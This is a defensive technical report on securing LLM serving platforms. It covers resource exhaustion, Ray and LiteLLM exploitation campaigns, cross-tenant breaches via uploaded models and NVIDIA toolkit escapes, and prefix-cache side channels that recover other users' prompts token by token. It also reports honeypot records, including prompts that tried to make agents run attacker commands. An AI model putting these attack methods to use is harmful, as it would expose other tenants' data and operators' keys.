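Reserving the maximum price of each request limits how many requests honest users can run at once, because most answers are much shorter than the maximum. At illustrative prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a request with 10,000 input tokens and an answer of 18,000 tokens costs $0.50. If the maximum answer is 32,000 tokens, the gateway has to reserve $0.85. A customer with $10 left can then run only 11 such requests at once, although the money would pay for 20.

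A lower maximum answer length allows more requests at once. The gateway must make a new reservation whenever it retries a failed request, since the provider may charge for both attempts. If the gateway crashes, it must be able to release abandoned reservations, but it should first check whether the provider completed the work.

### What each limit costs ordinary users

Output caps are the simplest protection, and they performed well in the tests by Miao and colleagues. But they also cut off legitimate work, such as long reports and difficult programming tasks. A cap can stop a reasoning model before it has written any visible answer, so the customer pays but gets nothing useful. Operators can reduce these problems by setting a modest default cap and letting customers with a good payment history request a higher one.

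Separate queues for each tenant prevent head-of-line blocking, where one customer's long request holds up everyone else's, because the scheduler can move on to another customer's request. Under fair queuing, the scheduler first serves the customers who have recently used the fewest resources. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* warns that an aggressive version of fair queuing can starve legitimate users with long documents. Fair queuing also doesn't take memory from requests already running, so those can still slow down everyone's answers.

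A quota on cache memory can stop one tenant from filling the cache, but the right size is hard to choose. If ten tenants share 40 GiB equally, each gets 4 GiB, and none can run a 32,768-token conversation that needs 10 GiB. A 15 GiB quota would allow it, but three accounts working together could then fill the cache. Separate replicas at a higher price may better serve customers who need very long prompts.

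Admission control means deciding whether to accept a request. A server that is nearly full can refuse new requests immediately and tell the client when to retry, which is usually better than accepting a request that will time out after a minute. It can also let short requests go ahead of a long one that doesn't fit. The long request then needs a guaranteed turn after a certain wait, or a steady stream of short requests could delay it indefinitely.

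A service with untrusted customers should start with output caps and budget reservations, which limit the damage from any single request or key. If customers share replicas, it also needs tenant queues and cache quotas. None of these measures can distinguish a Sudoku hidden in a document from a hard but legitimate question, and Kumar and colleagues found existing defenses against their hidden-puzzle attack largely ineffective or harmful to the model's work. An application that reads outside documents therefore needs its own limit on reasoning for each task.

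### The privileges of scaling software

Software that adds computing power needs permissions that are valuable to an attacker. The standard Kubernetes autoscaler needs relatively few, because it only reads measurements and changes the number of copies of an existing service. Anyone who can falsify those measurements can make it rent GPUs but can't use it to choose what runs on them.

Controllers that manage whole clusters often have broader powers. KubeRay, for example, runs Ray on Kubernetes. Ray is an open-source system for spreading Python programs across machines, and vLLM can use it to run workers on several servers. According to Ray's documentation, KubeRay can create a secret token for each cluster and pass it to the cluster's machines. An attacker who took over the controller could probably obtain the token for every cluster it manages.

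Operators should confine such a controller to the part of Kubernetes where it manages services and set a GPU quota that the controller has no permission to change. The quota then limits the bill even if the controller fails or an attacker takes it over.

### Ray and the ShadowRay campaigns

Ray has an interface for submitting jobs, which are programs for the cluster to run. For years, this interface had no login. Ray's security guide warns that anyone who can reach the interface can run any code on the cluster. It tells operators to enforce isolation outside Ray.

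Researchers reported Ray's missing login as a vulnerability, CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputes this. According to Tenable's *CVE-2023-48022*, Anyscale considers the report irrelevant because Ray is meant only for strictly controlled networks. Ray was designed for such networks, but many operators put it on the internet anyway, and the dispute left them without a patch to close the interface.

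In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers were using the interface to steal secrets and mine cryptocurrency, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz described a second campaign, by different attackers, that may have begun in September 2024. These attackers first submitted small jobs that made a server contact an address they watched, to learn which clusters would accept their commands. They then used Ray's scheduling functions to start malicious programs on every machine in a cluster.

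The attackers wanted the computing power itself. They looked for clusters with A100 GPUs, capped processor use at about 60% to avoid attention, and hid their GPU use from Ray's dashboard. They also shut down rival groups' mining programs. At $3.50 per GPU-hour, a hijacked cluster of eight A100s would cost its owner $672 a day. If the cluster scales automatically, malicious jobs that request more resources could cause it to add more rented machines.

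Lumelsky and Elbaz count more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Attackers had compromised only some of these servers, and others were honeypots. Toyama (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Under Siege*, reports that after Lumelsky and Elbaz's report, established botnets (networks of hijacked computers) were also exploiting the flaw.

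A private network didn't fully protect Ray either. Its dashboard tried to block requests from browsers by checking whether the browser's description of itself began with "Mozilla". *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that browsers can change that description. A malicious website could therefore use a visitor's browser to reach Ray on the visitor's own machine or network (CVE-2025-62593). The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed real attacks on August 17, 2026, and gave federal agencies until August 20 to fix the flaw.

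Ray 2.52.0 fixed the browser flaw and added authentication with a shared token, but left it off by default. GCVE's *GHSA-gx77-xgc2-4888* (2025) records that default as another vulnerability, CVE-2025-34351. An operator who installed 2.52.0 to meet CISA's deadline could still have had an open job interface. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns on token authentication by default for local clusters, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters. In 2.59, the command that starts a cluster's main machine still runs without authentication if it finds no token, and only prints a warning.

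Operators should explicitly turn on Ray's token authentication and also restrict network access to the cluster. Everyone who uses a cluster shares one token, which doesn't expire and is sent unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption. Red Hat's OpenShift AI 3.0 automatically blocks connections to a Ray cluster from other applications. Ray doesn't isolate jobs within a cluster, so teams that don't trust one another need separate clusters.

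## Isolation between customers

A managed serving platform runs many customers' work on the same hardware, and some platforms also run models that customers upload. Each customer should see only its own models, prompts and answers, but customers often share several parts of the system.

| Shared part | Why tenants share it | What an attacker could learn or change |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes cluster | One control system manages all the machines | Other tenants' secrets and containers |
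| GPU host | GPUs are expensive and often idle | Files and memory of other containers on the machine |
| Container runtime, the software that starts containers | Every container on the host depends on it | Control of the host |
| Image registry | The platform stores its finished container images in one place | The software that other tenants run |
| KV cache | Repeated text needs less computation | Whether someone else sent a particular text |
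| Network path | Answers travel over networks that others can watch | The topic of a conversation |

The most serious breaches began with uploaded models. A model can contain code, so if a platform accepts uploaded models, a malicious tenant can run commands on it without exploiting any flaw. The tenant needs to exploit a flaw only to escape its own container.

### Uploaded models at Hugging Face

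Hugging Face's Inference API lets people try a model on the company's servers. In 2024, researchers at Wiz uploaded a private copy of GPT-2 with their own code in its pickle file, and the service ran the code when they used the model. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and labeled dangerous ones, but still let users run them.

The researchers' container was in a Kubernetes cluster on Amazon's cloud. From inside it, they could query the metadata service for the host machine's cloud identity and exchange that identity for a Kubernetes token. They then listed the cluster's containers and read some of its secrets, which an attacker could have used to reach other customers' models. Wiz recommends the second version of Amazon's metadata service with a hop limit, which keeps the service's replies from reaching containers on the host.

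Hugging Face also hosts small applications in a service called Spaces. Running applications were well isolated, but the researchers could run code while the platform was building their application. The build machine stored finished images in a registry shared with other customers, and the researchers could read and overwrite every image in it. An attacker could have inserted malicious code into another customer's application without entering that customer's container.

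Hugging Face reports that it fixed all the issues and strengthened the isolation of the environments where models run. It decided against banning pickle files because many of its users still depended on them.

### Replicate and SAP

Replicate runs models that customers package with a tool called Cog. An article reposted by Vulners reports that Wiz uploaded a malicious Cog container and could have accessed the prompts and results of all of Replicate's customers. Plushcap's *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, a summary of Replicate's own notice, attributes this to containers that shared a view of the network and to unencrypted internal traffic. Within 24 hours of learning of the problem in January 2024, Replicate encrypted that traffic and removed some network privileges from model containers.

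Wiz researchers later broke in by another route, which Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) describe in *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*. They used a flaw in NVIDIA's software to leave their container and read the host's files, where they found the password to a central Redis database that held the queue of customers' prompts and results. They could have read or altered both, even for private models. Encrypting the traffic did not prevent this, because the host stored the password.

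SAP AI Core, a service for training and running models, lets customers run their own code. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes a network proxy beside each container that blocked access to the internal network but exempted its own traffic. SAP stopped customers from running containers as root, but let them use the proxy's user account. The researchers ran their container under that account, which exempted their traffic from the restrictions.

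Several services on SAP AI Core's internal network required no login. One was Tiller, an outdated tool for installing software on Kubernetes. Wiz researchers used it to become administrators of the whole cluster and read the cloud credentials that customers had stored there, which gave access to systems outside SAP AI Core. SAP released a first fix on February 16, 2024, but Wiz bypassed it 12 days later using two new flaws. SAP had fixed all the reported flaws by May 15.

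These breaches are old, and the providers have repaired them. The breaches still show why a provider can't rely on the container alone. At Hugging Face and SAP, the researchers got most of the access they sought through internal services that accepted requests from any machine on the network. A registry or database needs to check which tenant sent a request, even when it comes from inside the network.

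### Escapes through NVIDIA's toolkit

A container can't use a GPU until software on the host connects it to the GPU driver. On NVIDIA hardware, that software is usually the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which runs with high privileges while it prepares containers that may come from an untrusted tenant.

CVE-2024-0132, the flaw that Ben-Sasson and Riancho used at Replicate, arose because the toolkit checked that a set of file paths stayed inside the container before connecting them one at a time. Connecting one path could change where a later one led, so a specially prepared image could bring the host's entire file system into the container. Version 1.16.2 fixed the flaw. The researchers also used it at DigitalOcean's Paperspace, a GPU cloud, where they found credentials for a Kubernetes cluster of more than 700 machines. The credentials gave access to customers' models, source code and secrets.

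Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes another escape, CVE-2025-23266, which has a severity score of 9.0. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program (a hook) as a privileged process on the host. The hook accepted environment variables from the container image, including one that can make Linux programs load an additional library. A malicious image could use that variable to load the attacker's code into the hook and give the attacker root access to the host.

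The flaw affects toolkit versions up to 1.17.7, though versions before 1.17.5 are vulnerable in only one operating mode. Version 1.17.8 fixes it, and operators who can't upgrade can disable the hook. An attack arrives inside a container image, so a host can be vulnerable even if nobody can reach it from the internet. Hosts that run customers' images or images from public registries should therefore be secured first. The reference deployment runs only its operator's own image, so an attacker would have to tamper with that image or persuade someone to run another.

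In MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, CISA listed no exploitation as of July 18, 2025. Wiz had published the details only a day earlier, so this is little evidence that nobody used the flaw later.

### Flaws in hosted Azure services

Customers may learn very little about a flaw that a provider fixes in its own hosted service. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-32213 (GCVE-0-2026-32213)* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's record of a flaw in Azure AI Foundry, a platform for building and hosting AI applications. Microsoft attributes the flaw to improper authorization, which let an unauthorized attacker gain higher privileges over the network. It gives the flaw the maximum score of 10.0.

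The record doesn't mention access to other tenants' data. Microsoft scored the flaw on the assumption that damage extends beyond the vulnerable component's security boundary, which is consistent with a cross-tenant flaw but doesn't prove one. NVD scored it 9.8, assuming that damage stays within that boundary. CISA listed no exploitation on April 3, 2026, the day after Microsoft disclosed the flaw.

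Microsoft's *Azure AI Foundry Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) describes a second access-control flaw, CVE-2026-35435, in agents that customers publish from Foundry to Microsoft 365. Microsoft says customers don't need to do anything about it. GCVE lists a server-side request forgery flaw in Azure OpenAI, CVE-2025-53767, but doesn't indicate whether it affected other tenants. Both records are too short to help customers find out whether an attacker saw their data.

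### What a fast answer reveals

A tenant can learn about other tenants' prompts without running any code on the server. If tenants share a prefix cache, an answer that starts unusually quickly suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers for this in September and October 2024. They controlled both the victim's and the attacker's accounts:

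1. The victim's account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, in some tests up to 25 times.
2. The attacker's account sent a prompt with the same first 95% but a different ending, and measured the time to the first token.
3. For comparison, the researchers timed a completely new random prompt, which could not be in the cache.
4. They collected 250 measurements of each kind and compared them.

Let F_hit(t) be the share of possible cache hits answered within t seconds, and F_miss(t) the same share for the new prompts. The test measures the largest gap between the two:

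D = maximum over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)].

Without a shared cache, D should be close to zero. The researchers reported caching only if chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 million tests.

Researchers detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between unrelated customers. The seven included OpenAI and Azure, for embedding models, and Perplexity and Replicate, for chat models. The chat models tested at Anthropic and OpenAI shared a cache only within one organization, as those companies' documentation stated. After the researchers reported their results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations.

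Timing tests can fail to detect caching. DeepSeek's responses included the number of tokens that came from its cache, yet Gu and colleagues found no timing difference. DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate, but another provider could share a cache between users and still pass the test.

The attack also requires a fairly long shared beginning. The researchers measured how well response times separated cache hits from misses using average precision, which is 1 if every hit ranks ahead of every miss. Most scores were near 0.8, but they fell to chance as the shared beginning became shorter. The attack is therefore best suited to checking a specific guess, such as whether a competitor has submitted a certain contract.

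Gu and colleagues could not recover unknown prompts one token at a time. They could not reliably detect a single additional cached token, and repeating a measurement was difficult because making a guess added it to the cache.

### Recovering a prompt from the order of answers

In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recovered prompts by watching the order of answers instead of their speed. They attacked SGLang while it was using a scheduling policy called longest prefix match, which gives priority to waiting requests that have more of their beginning already in the cache. A single matching token can change a request's place in the queue.

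Suppose a victim has sent "My doctor says I have diabetes", and the attacker already knows the first four words. The attacker uses their own language model to generate possible next words, such as "should", "have" and "need". They then send a request for each candidate word, with a batch of identical filler requests before and after the whole set. The fillers start with the same four words and end with a very unlikely fifth.

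If customers share a cache and the scheduler first serves the requests that match the most cached tokens, an attacker can recover another customer's prompt one token at a time. The attacker sends filler requests and places guesses at the next token between them. The first fillers occupy the GPU, which makes the other requests wait, and add their own text to the cache. The correct guess (for example, "have") then matches as many cached tokens as the waiting fillers and keeps its place between them, while the wrong guesses match one token fewer and move to the back of the queue. The attacker sees which guess returned early, adds it to the known text and repeats the process.

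The study reports average success rates of 95% when the attacker knows nothing about the prompt, 99% when the attacker knows its template and 98% when the attacker knows the user's input but wants the template. These rates count partial recoveries as successes. The number of complete recoveries depends much more on the kind of prompt:

| Kind of prompt | Complete recoveries, no prior knowledge | Average guesses per prompt | Complete recoveries, template known | Average guesses per prompt |
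|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fill-in-the-blank templates | 56 of 180 | 4,843 | 170 of 180 | 3,115 |
| Role descriptions | 120 of 153 | 1,502 | 151 of 153 | 1,234 |
| Single instructions | 899 of 1,000 | 2,183 | 997 of 1,000 | 948 |

Prompts built from known templates are at serious risk, because the part the attacker must guess is often short and private. In one example, the attacker needed 60 guesses to learn a user's gender, age, weight and height from a health application's prompt. That count excludes filler requests, so a real attack would need many more requests.

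Wu and colleagues ran their tests on a single A100 GPU, and the attacker used the same model as the victim's server to generate guesses. The tests in the table had only one victim. In other tests, recovered prompts became shorter once more than 200 people were using the server, because the server removed cached text sooner. The researchers didn't test public clouds, where an attacker's request may go to a different GPU from the victim's.

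A scheduler that serves requests in order of arrival doesn't produce this signal, so the attacker has to rely on timing. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) describes such an attack. Gu and colleagues considered the attack unlikely to threaten real services because it ran without network delays, required clearing the cache between measurements, and needed more than 200 measurements per token.

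The cache's block size also affects how hard it is to guess a cached prompt. vLLM reuses only complete blocks, which hold 16 tokens by default, so an attacker may have to guess many tokens at once. A known template weakens this protection. If it supplies 15 of a block's 16 tokens, the attacker has to guess only one.

### Gateways that merge their users

A gateway can undo the separation a model provider sets up between customers. OpenRouter, a hosted gateway, normally sends its users' requests to providers under its own account. A provider that keeps a separate cache for each organization then treats all those users as one customer.

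In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested this in November and December 2025 with a method based on the audit by Gu and colleagues. Fahey also used the cached-token counts that some providers report in their responses.

| Provider | Separate accounts, direct access | Separate OpenRouter users | Separate OpenRouter users with their own provider keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing detected | Sharing, from reported cache use | No sharing detected |
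| Fireworks | No sharing detected | Sharing, from response times | No sharing detected |
| OpenAI | No sharing detected | Sharing in 4.8% of requests | No sharing detected |

The study covers only one model per provider. A few of its statistics differ between the text and the results table, but not enough to change any of these findings. The reported cache use is especially strong evidence because a slow network can't produce it. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report. Promptfoo summarizes a later study, *KeyPooling*, which observed sharing between customers in five gateway configurations that the researchers had deliberately set up to combine customers.

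The LiteLLM gateway in the reference deployment could cause the same problem, since it replaces many virtual keys with one provider key. This may be acceptable for a single team, but tenants that don't trust one another need provider keys from separate organizations, because two keys from the same organization may still share a cache. OpenAI's `prompt_cache_key` setting isn't a substitute because, as Fahey explains, it only influences which server receives a request, and two tenants can still end up on the same one.

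### Salts and weak hashes

On a self-hosted vLLM server, the operator can separate tenants' caches with a salt, an extra value that changes how the server labels cached text. vLLM labels each block with a hash:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), tokens in block i, other data).

Each block's hash includes the previous block's hash, so it depends on everything earlier in the prompt. vLLM adds the salt to the first block, which changes the hashes of all the blocks after it. Two tenants with different salts can send identical prompts without using each other's cache.

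vLLM added the `cache_salt` request field in version 0.9, according to *Governing the KV Cache*. The gateway should set this field and overwrite any value from the caller, because an attacker who can supply another tenant's salt can probe that tenant's cache. A long random salt is safer than a customer name or number because it is harder to guess.

Salts work only if the hash function reliably gives different texts different hashes. If two texts collide, meaning they have the same hash, the runtime may answer one tenant's prompt using results it calculated for another's. vLLM used to rely on Python's built-in hash function, which became easier to predict with Python 3.12, so an attacker could prepare colliding prompts in advance (CVE-2025-25183, fixed in 0.7.2). vLLM's image hash included the pixel data but not the dimensions, so two differently shaped images could have the same hash (CVE-2025-46722,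 fixed in 0.9.0).

OSV's *CVE-2026-10813* (2026) concerns a weak hash in LMCache. The name of the affected function, `hex_hash_to_int16`, indicates that it shortens a hash to 16 bits, which allows only 65,536 values. Two of about 300 random items would probably share a value. The flaw has a severity score of only 1.1 because the attack is difficult and requires access to the machine. Version 0.5.5 fixes it, but operators need 0.5.6 anyway to fix LMCache's code-execution flaw.

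### What separate caches cost

Gu and colleagues expect per-user caches to keep much of the benefit of a shared cache, because different users seldom send prompts that begin with the same long text. That assumption is reasonable for private conversations, but many applications put the same long instructions before every user's question.

Suppose the support application's instructions are 6,000 tokens long. At 320 KiB per token, as in the earlier example, they take up 1.8 GiB of cache. If every user has a separate salt, each needs a separate copy, and a 40 GiB cache holds at most 21 copies, not counting the users' questions. With more active users than that, the server must keep removing copies and recomputing them. One salt for the whole application requires only one copy, but lets its users probe one another's prompts.

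Yan and Zhang (2026) found in *Mirage* that separating caches increased the median wait for the first token by about 45% for a 14-billion-parameter model under moderate load, and several-fold for smaller models as load increased.

A provider can instead share the cache and delay fast answers so that they look like cache misses. Users lose the speed, but the provider still saves GPU time. Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, delays answers selectively. An attacker recovering an unknown text has to try many continuations of the same beginning, so Mirage counts them. Once the count passes a limit, it sets a delay based on the server's recent cache misses. It delays every token of the answer equally, because if it delayed only the first, the next few would arrive in a burst that reveals the cache hit.

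In tests on SGLang, Mirage reduced the success rate of three published attacks to nearly that of random guessing, and the server handled up to 1.6 times as many requests as with separate caches. But Mirage offers little protection against an attacker with one specific guess. For example, checking whether a rival has uploaded a known document might take only a few requests, too few to trigger the delay. Mirage also does not protect private text that it misclassifies as public.

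*CachePrune* (2026) proposes sharing only the parts of a prompt that aren't sensitive. This depends even more on classifying text correctly, and a business's confidential document may contain no names, account numbers or other obvious signs that it is sensitive. For tenants with such documents, separate salts are worth the extra computation.

### What encrypted streams reveal

Someone watching the network can learn about a conversation without having an account on the platform. Encryption hides the text of an answer but not the size of the messages that carry it. When a server streams an answer token by token, the message sizes reflect the tokens' lengths, and the gaps between messages show how quickly the model produced the tokens. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct parts of encrypted answers.

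Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* study, published in November 2025, tried only to identify the topic of a conversation. The researchers recorded message sizes and timing for questions about the legality of money laundering and for unrelated questions, then trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of question apart. They tested 28 models, and the classifiers' average precision was often above 98%.

A classifier with a high score can still be of little use for surveillance if the topic is rare. With 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the unrelated ones produces 100 false alarms for each real match. The researchers therefore estimated how a stricter classifier would perform at that ratio. For many models, they reported 100% precision, meaning no false alarms, and the classifier found 5% to 20% of the conversations about the topic.

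That estimate is somewhat uncertain because the researchers tested on only some of their roughly 11,700 unrelated questions. A classifier could make no mistakes on that sample and still raise a few false alarms in every 10,000 conversations. Even so, the attack would give an internet provider or government a much shorter list of people to investigate.

OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random text of varying length to each streamed message. Mistral added similar padding, and xAI introduced a protection. OpenAI lets customers turn the padding off to save bandwidth, which is sensible only on a network they trust. Microsoft considers the attack no longer a practical risk for Azure with padding. But in the study's tests, random padding, grouping several tokens and sending extra messages each weakened the attack without stopping it completely.

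Operators who serve their own models can add padding at the gateway. An application that doesn't need to display the answer as it is generated can turn streaming off, which hides the size and timing of individual tokens but not the approximate length of the whole answer.

### Choosing a form of isolation

Containers on the same host share its operating-system kernel, the core software that controls the hardware. Ben-Sasson and Riancho advise against relying on containers alone and recommend virtual machines or gVisor, which adds a layer between a container and the kernel. A micro-virtual machine is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. If the container and the GPU toolkit both run inside one, an attacker who escapes from the container still has to break out of the virtual machine.

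A dedicated host is a physical machine that serves only one tenant. Confidential computing encrypts a virtual machine's memory and, on GPUs that support it, protects data on the GPU too, so that the provider's administrators can't read it. The customer can also check which software is running before sending any data.

| Method | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Containers | Ordinary access to other tenants' files and processes | Escapes through the kernel or GPU toolkit; shared registries and databases |
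| Micro-virtual machines | Most container escapes | Flaws in the virtualization software; shared registries and databases |
| Dedicated hosts | Access to another tenant through the same machine | Shared registries, databases and cluster controls |
| Confidential computing | Reading of protected memory by administrators or an attacker on the host | Malicious code inside the protected machine; shared caches; traffic analysis |
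| Tenant salts | Prefix-cache probing between tenants | Probing within a tenant; code execution; traffic analysis |
| Stream padding | Much of the information in message sizes | Timing and some information about length; all attacks on the server |

None of the first four methods prevents prefix-cache probing if all tenants use the same copy of vLLM inside the protected environment. Giving each tenant its own runtime and cache prevents this probing and also stops one tenant from filling another's KV cache. But every runtime then needs its own copy of the model's weights in GPU memory, which is too expensive for customers who send only occasional requests.

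A platform that accepts uploaded models should give each tenant at least a separate virtual machine, because the uploads may contain hostile code. Each virtual machine also needs credentials that work only for its own tenant's images, queue and storage. A platform that offers the same fixed model to all tenants can reasonably share a runtime between them, with salts assigned by the gateway and padding on every stream. Customers with legal or medical records may still prefer a dedicated runtime, since the kind of KV cache bug that Zhao and colleagues found could let one tenant's request corrupt another's answer even when their salts differ.

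## Attacks observed on exposed gateways and servers

Researchers read code or tested their own servers to find most of the flaws described so far. Evidence about real attackers comes from internet scans, decoy servers and a few break-ins that security companies investigated. Most of these attackers wanted computing power for mining cryptocurrency, or keys for paid models.

### Counting exposed systems

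Wiz produced the most useful count of exposed gateways because it tested whether a stranger could get in. In February 2026, it used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find 3,074 LiteLLM gateways and checked whether they accepted the example master key from LiteLLM's setup guide. According to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026), 294 did. Of these, 191 had no master key, so any key would have worked, and the other 103 used the example key.

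There is no newer figure. Wiz found more than 85,000 apparent LiteLLM gateways in August, but most seemed to be honeypots or test systems. Honeypot operators often choose weak keys on purpose, so a percentage from the August scan would be a poor guide to real gateways.

Other surveys cover more systems but establish less about each one. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of them behind HTTP authentication. Some of the other 98% may still have restricted access, since a server can show a public status page but require an API key to run a model.

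*Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports a much larger count of 267,915 servers with exposed AI-related software in July 2026, up 63% in nine months. The count comes from Censys, a company that scans the whole public IPv4 internet. But 113,926 of the servers ran n8n, a tool for automating office workflows, so the total is a poor guide to the number of exposed model servers. Censys notes that exposure doesn't prove a server is vulnerable or compromised.

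The counts of Ollama servers differ even more. Ollama is a popular program for running open models on one's own computer, and it has no login. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269 open servers in February. A month earlier, The Hacker News (2026) had reported 175,000, a figure from the security researchers at SentinelLABS and from Censys. Much of the gap probably arises because LeakIX counted the servers visible at the time, whereas SentinelLABS and Censys collected observations over many months. A long-running scan includes servers that have since closed, and it may count a home computer several times as its internet address changes.

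Besides querying an open Ollama server, strangers can delete its models, fill its disk with new ones, or create a model with their own instructions, according to insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*. SC Media reports that 48% of the hosts in the SentinelLABS study offered tool calling, and connects this with code execution. The risk is lower than this widely repeated figure suggests, because the tools run in a separate application and an Ollama server that supports tool calling may have none connected to it.

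*Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) argues that to confirm a server is open, researchers need to find an open port and evidence of both the serving software and a model behind it. Intruder went further and sent the word "Hello" to open Ollama servers that listed a model. An answer doesn't prove that the server belongs to a real organization, since a honeypot can also answer.

Most of the companies behind these counts sell protection against the problem they measure. Censys sells tools for finding exposed systems, Mysterium sells a VPN and Wiz sells cloud security. Their data may be sound, but they have a reason to lead with the largest total. Operators learn more from the smaller figures that come from testing access, such as Wiz's 294.

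### What the decoys recorded

Wiz also ran honeypots that imitated LiteLLM, Ollama and other AI software. Its *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* (August 2026) describes attackers who adapted their methods to each product.

On LiteLLM, the attacker used the flaw in the endpoints that test a tool server. The attacker submitted a false tool server whose start command ran a program that downloaded and started a cryptocurrency miner. The program then replied as a working tool server would, so the test appeared to succeed. It also deleted its folder after starting the miner, which kept running in memory, so an administrator would have found little on the disk.

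Some attackers searched for LiteLLM's master key by its internal name and checked the places where LiteLLM usually keeps its settings. Wiz reports that they extracted the key from the running gateway's memory, but the command it reproduces starts a separate Python process, which would load its own copy of LiteLLM and normally could not see the gateway's memory. The command is better evidence that the attackers knew LiteLLM well than that they got the key from memory.

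In the same sessions, attackers asked the model for its name. From the answer, they could learn which provider was behind the gateway, and so whether its key was worth stealing.

Attackers targeted honeypots for agent software differently, with prompts that tried to make an agent run a command that would look up an internet address the attacker was watching. If the lookup occurred, the attacker knew the agent had run the command, even if the agent's answer revealed nothing. Wiz did not capture the wording of these prompts and reconstructed it from the commands that ran. In successful sessions, the attacker ended by installing a miner.

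Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* reports that decoy LiteLLM gateways received about 3,900 requests to their administrative endpoints from 73 IP addresses between February and June 2026. About 1,000 of those requests went to the endpoint that changes the configuration.

| What callers tried | Likely purpose |
|---|---|
| Sending no key, or a common default master key | Find gateways that anyone can control |
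| Setting the logo path to a file of secrets, then requesting the logo | Read provider keys and the database password |
| Creating keys and administrator accounts | Keep access after the operator changes the master key |
| Listing keys, users, teams and spending | Find out what the gateway is worth |
| Deleting models | Disrupt the service |
| Using a trick that works on some JavaScript programs | Become an administrator; it has no effect on LiteLLM, which is written in Python |

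The article's title refers to an attack that Zenity's researchers reproduced in their laboratory. The callers they recorded were looking for badly configured gateways. These callers overwhelmingly sent no key or a default master key, and none used a read-only account.

Zenity also stresses that the first configuration requests arrived on April 7, one day after the publication of the flaw that let any user change the configuration. The requests that clearly exploited that flaw, by asking for secret files, came between May 5 and May 12. The earlier requests may have been general probing.

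The number of requests is a poor measure of the number of attackers. In a second log, covering April 7 to June 1, Zenity Labs recorded 2,721 requests from 21 addresses. Of these requests, 2,704 tried to make the gateway test a connection to the attacker's server, with the master key as the password. One automated tool probably sent all 2,704, because they had the same browser description, and each address was active on a single day and typically sent exactly 159 requests.

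The requests used LiteLLM's example key. A gateway that accepted them either had no master key or had one the attacker already knew. The tool's operator may only have been looking for gateways on which the method worked, since the same request could name a provider key instead.

OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarizes an experiment that ran an open MCP tool server as a decoy from May to July 2026. About 1,000 sources reached the server, 596 of them used MCP, and only 24 went on to exploit the server. Those 24 ran 628 commands and made 248 searches for stored secrets. In three cases, someone later tried stolen credentials on a live Amazon account, in two of them to run models.

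Attackers hijacked Zenity's decoys to attack third parties and run their own operations, according to Expert Insights' *Attackers Exploit Enterprise AI Infrastructure To Launch Cyber Attacks* (2026). Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) reports that Wiz's honeypots recorded exploitation of LiteLLM's MCP login flaw on July 7, ten weeks after the fix but one day before the flaw's CVE record appeared. Shriki confirmed that hundreds of public gateways had this flaw.

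Decoys show what happens to systems that anyone can reach, but not how often attackers break into well-protected gateways or what they do with a real company's data.

### A break-in at a LiteLLM gateway

In August 2026, Microsoft described an intrusion at a real LiteLLM gateway. Its security software on the machine recorded these stages:

1. The gateway's own process started Python programs and command shells, which ordinary model traffic would not require.
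2. The attacker's code read the gateway's environment variables and picked out provider keys, the master key, passwords and the database address. It sent them to the attacker's server and had three ways of making the connection, in case the network blocked one.
3. The code downloaded more programs and gave them names that resembled normal system services. One of them checked the machine for other attackers' miners.
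4. The attacker prepared the machine for mining, changed a processor setting to speed it up, and removed rival miners from the list of scheduled tasks.
5. Using the stolen database address, which contained the password, the attacker copied LiteLLM's tables of models and virtual keys and sent them out in small pieces.
6. The attacker added a login key to a service account, created scheduled tasks and marked files as unchangeable to make them harder to remove.

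Microsoft did not observe how the attacker got in. It has high confidence that the attacker exploited the exposed gateway, probably by combining the tool-test flaw with the Starlette flaw that bypasses the login. The first-stage commands came from the gateway's process, not from a separate login to the machine, which supports exploitation of the gateway but doesn't establish that the attacker used both flaws. Someone with a stolen virtual key or a default master key could have used the tool-test flaw alone and left much the same traces.

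The mining software, XMRig, runs well on ordinary CPUs, so even a gateway without a GPU is worth hijacking. Mining may have been the least expensive part of the intrusion for the victim, because the copied tables could contain provider keys and addresses for every model behind the gateway.

Microsoft's two other cases had different targets. In one, the attacker modified a company's installation of RAGFlow, software for searching documents with a language model, to copy each new provider key as a user entered it. The attacker did not install a cryptocurrency miner. In the other, which involved the workflow system Kestra, the attacker read secrets from neighboring containers and mined cryptocurrency.

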